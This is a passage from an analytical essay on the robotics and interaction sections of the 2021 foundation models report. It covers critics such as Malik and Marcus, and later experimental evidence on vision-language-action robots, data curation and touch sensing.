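The filter did respond to the words. In a separate test, the block-moving robot's arm touched an object not named in the rule in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. But when the objects were new to the filter, the arm touched the forbidden one in 52% of runs. The filter worked best when the rule specified which colored block to pick up next. The robot built a three-block stack in the right order in 52% of runs with the filter and never without it.

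These are poor results for anyone hoping to make a robot safe by talking to it. The experiment was also easier than real use, because it had no human participants and the rules followed a fixed template. Real users give vaguer instructions. In *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots*, Lisondra, Benhabib and Nejat (2025) give "bring me that" as a typical request, and report that most robots that interact with people can't express uncertainty or ask what somebody meant.

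More importantly, a user of this filter could only choose among dangers that engineers had already defined. Tabbara and colleagues specified in advance how close counted as a collision. They had considered leaving such judgments to a vision-language model, which would have allowed much freer rules, but the best of the eleven they tested recognized only 56% of failures. The interaction section's hope for robots therefore remains mostly unrealized. Users' own values can also be unsafe, as with the participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study who preferred a collision to leaving the road.

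### What the two sections leave out

Neither section mentions privacy, although a household robot would carry cameras, and perhaps microphones, from room to room. The robotics section discusses broken objects but not injuries to people, bias, job losses, legal responsibility for accidents or deliberate misuse. The interaction section raises bias, misuse and the future of work, but mainly in relation to software. Other parts of the 2021 report cover several of these subjects, including surveillance by camera, so the robotics section's narrow account of the risks is partly a result of how the report was divided.

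Later researchers have taken a broader view. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need several layers of safeguards because people can trick them into unsafe actions. Andrea Bajcsy, who helped to develop the candy filter, now includes security and privacy in robot safety and wants everyday users to have a say in how robots behave, according to Kohlhaas (2026) in *Bajcsy Awarded Packard Fellowship for Science and Engineering*.

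The report also says little about recovery after an accident. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among earlier surveys that covered only some of the ways to prevent accidents and generally ignored what happens afterwards. The nine authors' only suggestion for recovery is to replace what the robot breaks. In a factory, an emergency stop button may be enough. At home, a robot that has knocked somebody over may need to move out of the way and call for help, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

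## The case against, and what later robot research shows

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told a Stanford workshop in 2021 that foundation models were "castles in the air". He gave his reasons that October in a short commentary, *Response on "Foundation Models"*. Malik accepts the embodiment hypothesis, the idea from cognitive science that intelligence emerges as an agent senses the world and acts in it. A baby picks up cups, drops them and spills from them long before it learns the word "cup", whereas GPT-3 had the word without any of that experience.

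Malik rejected the idea that language models could be the template for all AI research, though he conceded that the Stanford group might not have intended so strong a claim. He liked training a large general model and then fine-tuning it, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014. He called language models "quite useful" castles, and he didn't think AI had to copy how babies develop. He also thought that researchers habitually put too much into the current paradigm. In his view, it made sense for Google to invest in language models, but universities should be trying many different things.

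In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the Stanford group described the models' problems at length and then assumed that somebody would solve them "somehow". They quoted a sentence about foundation models helping a surgical robot to operate accurately, which gave no explanation of how. They also quoted the claim, from the summary of the interaction section Sadigh co-wrote, that foundation models "raise the ceiling for novel user interaction", which they thought sounded more like marketing than science.

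Marcus and Davis's best argument about robots concerns memory. They listed seven things that a general intelligence needs, starting with a model of the world that it keeps up to date. A home robot, they said, must keep track of what is in the house. If it puts the milk in the fridge and shuts the door, it should keep a record of where the milk is and update that record when somebody finishes it. A system that produces plausible continuations may do neither reliably. When they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, its continuation had the person drink the mixture and die. Current models are far better than GPT-3, but the point still applies to robots because their mistakes can injure people.

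The complaint about the interaction section is a little unfair, because it is about one line of a summary, and the section does explain how a community could build its own comment filter. The complaint fits the robotics section better, because Sadigh and her eight co-authors never explained how one model would produce dynamics, policies and rewards. But they did not assume the lack of data would resolve itself.

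### How far the two sides disagree

Bommasani and Liang replied on October 18, 2021, in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models*. They quoted Malik's list of what AI needs, which includes perception and action in a physical world, and agreed that it was important. They wrote that foundation models "can (and increasingly should) be grounded". Their examples were CLIP; MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos and their transcripts; and PIGLeT, which connects a language model to a model of how objects behave. They also cited the robotics section as evidence that their report treated grounding as critical, and denied ever calling these models the foundation of AI. They thanked Finn and Karamcheti, among others, for comments on the reply, but not Sadigh.

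CLIP and MERLOT only partly answer Malik. They connect words to pictures, but they don't act, and a model that has watched thousands of people pour juice has never poured any itself. The robotics section answers him better. Its main claim, that existing models won't suffice for robots, is very close to his own view. Malik and the section's nine authors agree that a language model alone can't run a robot.

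Malik and the nine authors seem to differ about where to begin. Malik's argument suggests starting with sensing and acting, so that language has something to refer to. The nine authors were willing to start from almost any useful recording, including text. Experiments can test this, at least in part.

### Sadigh's own view in 2023

Sadigh gave a talk at a control theory conference in December 2023. Her slides, *Foundation Models for Robotics* (2023), begin with the sceptics' case, which she calls "maybe a compelling one". The sceptics argue that controlling a robot is much harder than predicting the next word, and that the approach would need infinite data because the world is continuous. They add that earlier attempts to pretrain robots' vision had reached only 40–50% success on simple tasks, and that there was no real sign that robots could combine what they had learned in new ways. Sadigh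 also questions the fashion for using language models to plan a robot's tasks. Roboticists arguably knew how to do that already, so it may not have been the bottleneck.

Sadigh answered with a slide that reads "Let's Give Foundation Models a Chance". In her slides she asked how to build such models, how to use existing ones and what to be careful about, but she did not rebut the sceptics. One question was whether to curate robot data for quality, and the slide reads "Dorsa thinks yes, but not everyone agrees". The slides also mention pairwise comparisons, next to a question about how to ground existing models physically and socially. She also raised a risk that the robotics section had left out when she asked what the equivalent of GPT-3's bias would be in a robot.

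The doubts Sadigh stated are specific, and later experiments bear on most of them. She may have included them partly out of politeness to her audience, many of whom design controllers for a living and held these doubts themselves.

Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, date a shift in robotics to around 2022. Before that, engineers mostly used ready-made language and vision models to recognize objects or interpret commands, and built the rest of the robot's behaviour by hand. Later models produce the robot's actions themselves. Sadigh helped create two well-known resources of this period, both on Stanford ILIAD's 2024 publications list: Open X-Embodiment, a collection of data from many kinds of robot, and OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. Karamcheti, Nair, Finn and Liang, who also co-wrote the 2021 report, worked on OpenVLA with her.

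### Does learning from the web help a robot act?

In one of the most informative tests, the company Physical Intelligence built a vision-language-action model for a wheeled robot with two arms (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*). The researchers started with a model already trained on images and text from the web. They then trained it on about 400 hours of housework by such robots in about 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and more captioned images from the web. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than these wheeled robots doing housework. After training, the robot could put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket in three real homes that were new to it.

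Black and colleagues trained versions of the model with different data sources left out to see which ones mattered. They tested each version in mock homes on four tasks, with ten attempts per task. Leaving out the data from other robots made the results much worse, while removing the web data made no statistically significant difference. But the web data did help when an instruction named an unfamiliar kind of object, and when the model had to decide what to do next. They also tried GPT-4 as the planner, giving it a description of the task and a list of common steps to choose from, but it did worse than every other planner they tested.

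On this evidence, web data helps a robot mainly with understanding what to do. But every version started from the same web-trained model, so Black and colleagues were testing the effect of additional web data, not of web pretraining itself. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) reports that policies trained from scratch did more than 20% worse on every benchmark than policies that started from a pretrained vision-language model. Training a small number of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged also gave a better starting point than retraining the whole model. This suggests that the robot keeps using what the model learned from the web.

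Read literally, the claim that existing models "will not suffice" has held up. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, concludes that developers must adapt a pretrained vision-language model to robotics before it can connect words and images to actions. The most serious challenge to the claim comes from *VLA-0* (2025), which uses an existing vision-language model without changing its design. The model writes the robot's next movements as a string of whole numbers, just as it would write a sentence, and it outperformed specialized methods on benchmark tasks. But it first had to train on recordings of robot actions.

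The nine authors were less accurate about what would come next. They emphasized new models for robots, trained on different data, but developers now commonly add robot data to an existing model. Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, starts from Google's Gemma 3 and gets pictures of its next goal from a modified version of an existing image generator. This reuse is an example of the homogenization that the 2021 report warned about, because a defect in Gemma could now affect how a robot moves.

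π0.7 also weakens the sceptics' point about combining skills. Ai and colleagues had collected no robot data for toasting a bagel or for cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The robot couldn't do these tasks from a single command, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. They then used those instructions to train a planner, and the robot could do the tasks by itself about as well. In another test, it folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who were also trying this task with these arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

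It still does worse on new tasks, succeeding 60–80% of the time, compared with over 90% for many familiar ones. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large that they can't be certain which tasks are new. Similar kitchen appliances appear in their videos of people and in data from other groups. Even allowing for this uncertainty, it is no longer fair to say there is "no real sign" of combining skills.

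Marcus and Davis's point about the house has held up better. π0.7 receives up to six past images from each camera, taken a second apart, and its planner also receives the instructions it has already given. With these inputs, it matched specialized models on tests of memory. But a few seconds of images and a list of instructions don't record what is in each cupboard. A year earlier, Black and colleagues had listed remembering where objects are stored as future work, and had seen their robot open and close the same drawer several times while tidying up.

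### More data or better data

The developers of OpenVLA found that more data can make a robot perform worse. DROID is one of the largest and most varied robot datasets, with 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions, and Sadigh was one of its many authors. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OpenVLA team gave DROID much less weight in training because it hurt performance. Sadigh is also a senior author of that paper, which tests her 2023 opinion about curation.

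Hejna and colleagues wanted to pick out good demonstrations without asking people to grade them. Their measure is the mutual information between the situation S and the action A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the variety of the actions overall, and H(A | S) is how unpredictable they remain once the situation is known. Good demonstrations should have varied actions that follow predictably from the situation. Suppose a cup is on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and three operators steer the robot (an invented example):

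| Operator | H(A) | Remaining unpredictability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the cup | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Reaches left or right at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always reaches left | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only the first operator is worth learning from. For real recordings, Hejna and colleagues compress the images and movements into a few numbers and estimate each moment's contribution from how closely similar examples cluster. They average these estimates to score each demonstration, then discard the lowest-scoring ones.

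In a simulated task of moving a can, a policy trained on the selected demonstrations did over 10% better than one trained on all 300. Two of the real tasks used a single arm and 60 to 80 demonstrations each, half of them deliberately clumsy. Training on the better-scoring half always beat training on a random half. But for putting a pen in a cup, training on everything did slightly better than either, probably because even clumsy demonstrations taught the robot something about what it was seeing. With 15 attempts per policy, that difference could easily be chance. The score can also reward pauses, a known weakness of the method, because a robot that stands still is very predictable.

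These results support Sadigh's view, though only for small datasets. A larger experiment suggests it may be better to keep the poor data and label it. For π0.7, people scored the quality of recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and these labels were included in training. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. This should keep the model from copying mistakes in its data, such as burnt toast.

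Ai and colleagues tested the idea on laundry. They ranked their demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set, with and without labels. The robot kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but adding data without them could make it worse. People still had to judge the recordings, so labeling is arguably another form of curation, though it keeps all the data.

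The variety of the data matters as well. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most diverse tasks, the robot did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random 20%. Black and colleagues had earlier trained on between 3 and 104 locations, holding the number of training samples constant, and results generally improved with more locations. With all 104, the robot did about as well in the test homes as a model that had trained in them. Physical Intelligence ran both experiments on its own robots, so outside replication would be valuable, but both suggest that the sceptics' infinite data isn't necessary if the data is varied enough.

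Somebody still has to collect the data, and Sadigh and Bohg have tried leaving this to a robot. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent a robot through Stanford's East Asia Library for two weeks to photograph shelves. A vision-language model read the spines, and software checked its answers against the library's catalogue. Of 8,232 labelled images, 5,019 passed the check, and the researchers used these to train the model further. Its accuracy at identifying books rose from 32% to 71.8% on a test set of 71 images. It also got better at reading difficult English and Chinese text from outside the library.

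Most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of data, after which it levelled off. This is some evidence against the idea that more of the same data is enough, but it is weak evidence about robot control, because Grannen and colleagues improved only the model's reading. The arm moved through preset heights, and people had to step in 26 times. The library also had a catalogue to check the answers against, and tasks such as frying an egg have no equivalent.

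In *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues go further and argue that the scarce resource is well-recorded physical experience, not volume. They think a failed attempt can be valuable if the recording shows why it failed. This is plausible and fits the π0.7 results, but they offer no controlled experiment and are arguing for a facility they are building.

### Whether robots need touch

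Cameras may not be enough if intelligence grows out of sensing and acting, and the 2021 robotics section also expected touch to matter. But π0.7 can make espresso, peel vegetables and fold laundry using only camera images and the positions of its own joints, so not every task requires touch.

Touch matters much more when the robot's fingers block the view of what they are doing. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) makes the cleanest comparison, because it changed only the sensors and kept the demonstrations and policy design the same. Across three real tasks involving a lot of contact, adding wrist cameras raised success by 18 to 28 percentage points, while adding touch sensors instead raised it by 32 to 60. Touch sensors did better on all three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on two. In *Dex-X* (2026), a robot hand picked up a cube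 in 28 of 30 attempts with both vision and touch, 14 without vision and 11 without touch.

How a robot learns from touch also matters. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports an average of 70% on five tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb, against 26% with vision alone. When the researchers kept the touch sensors but stopped training the model to predict what the sensors would register, the average was 42%. This is good evidence for the 2021 section's proposal that models should learn by predicting a robot's sensory input.

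A robot may need touch only while it is learning. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), researchers trained a policy with touch and then used it to teach a second policy that had only cameras. On four real tasks, the second policy succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on vision alone. In simulation, it came within two percentage points of its teacher. This could matter commercially because touch sensors add cost and need maintenance.

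These researchers all chose tasks where touch should help, so the size of their gains is a poor measure of how much it would help with housework in general. Malik's emphasis on physical contact looks right for such tasks, but the order of learning he proposed seems less necessary. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added touch to a vision-language-action model that had never learned from it, using 50 demonstrations per task. The model averaged 71.3% on four real tasks, against 62.5% for a rival that had first trained on a large amount of touch data. None of these experiments trained a robot in the opposite order, from touch and movement to language, as a fairer test of Malik's view would also do.
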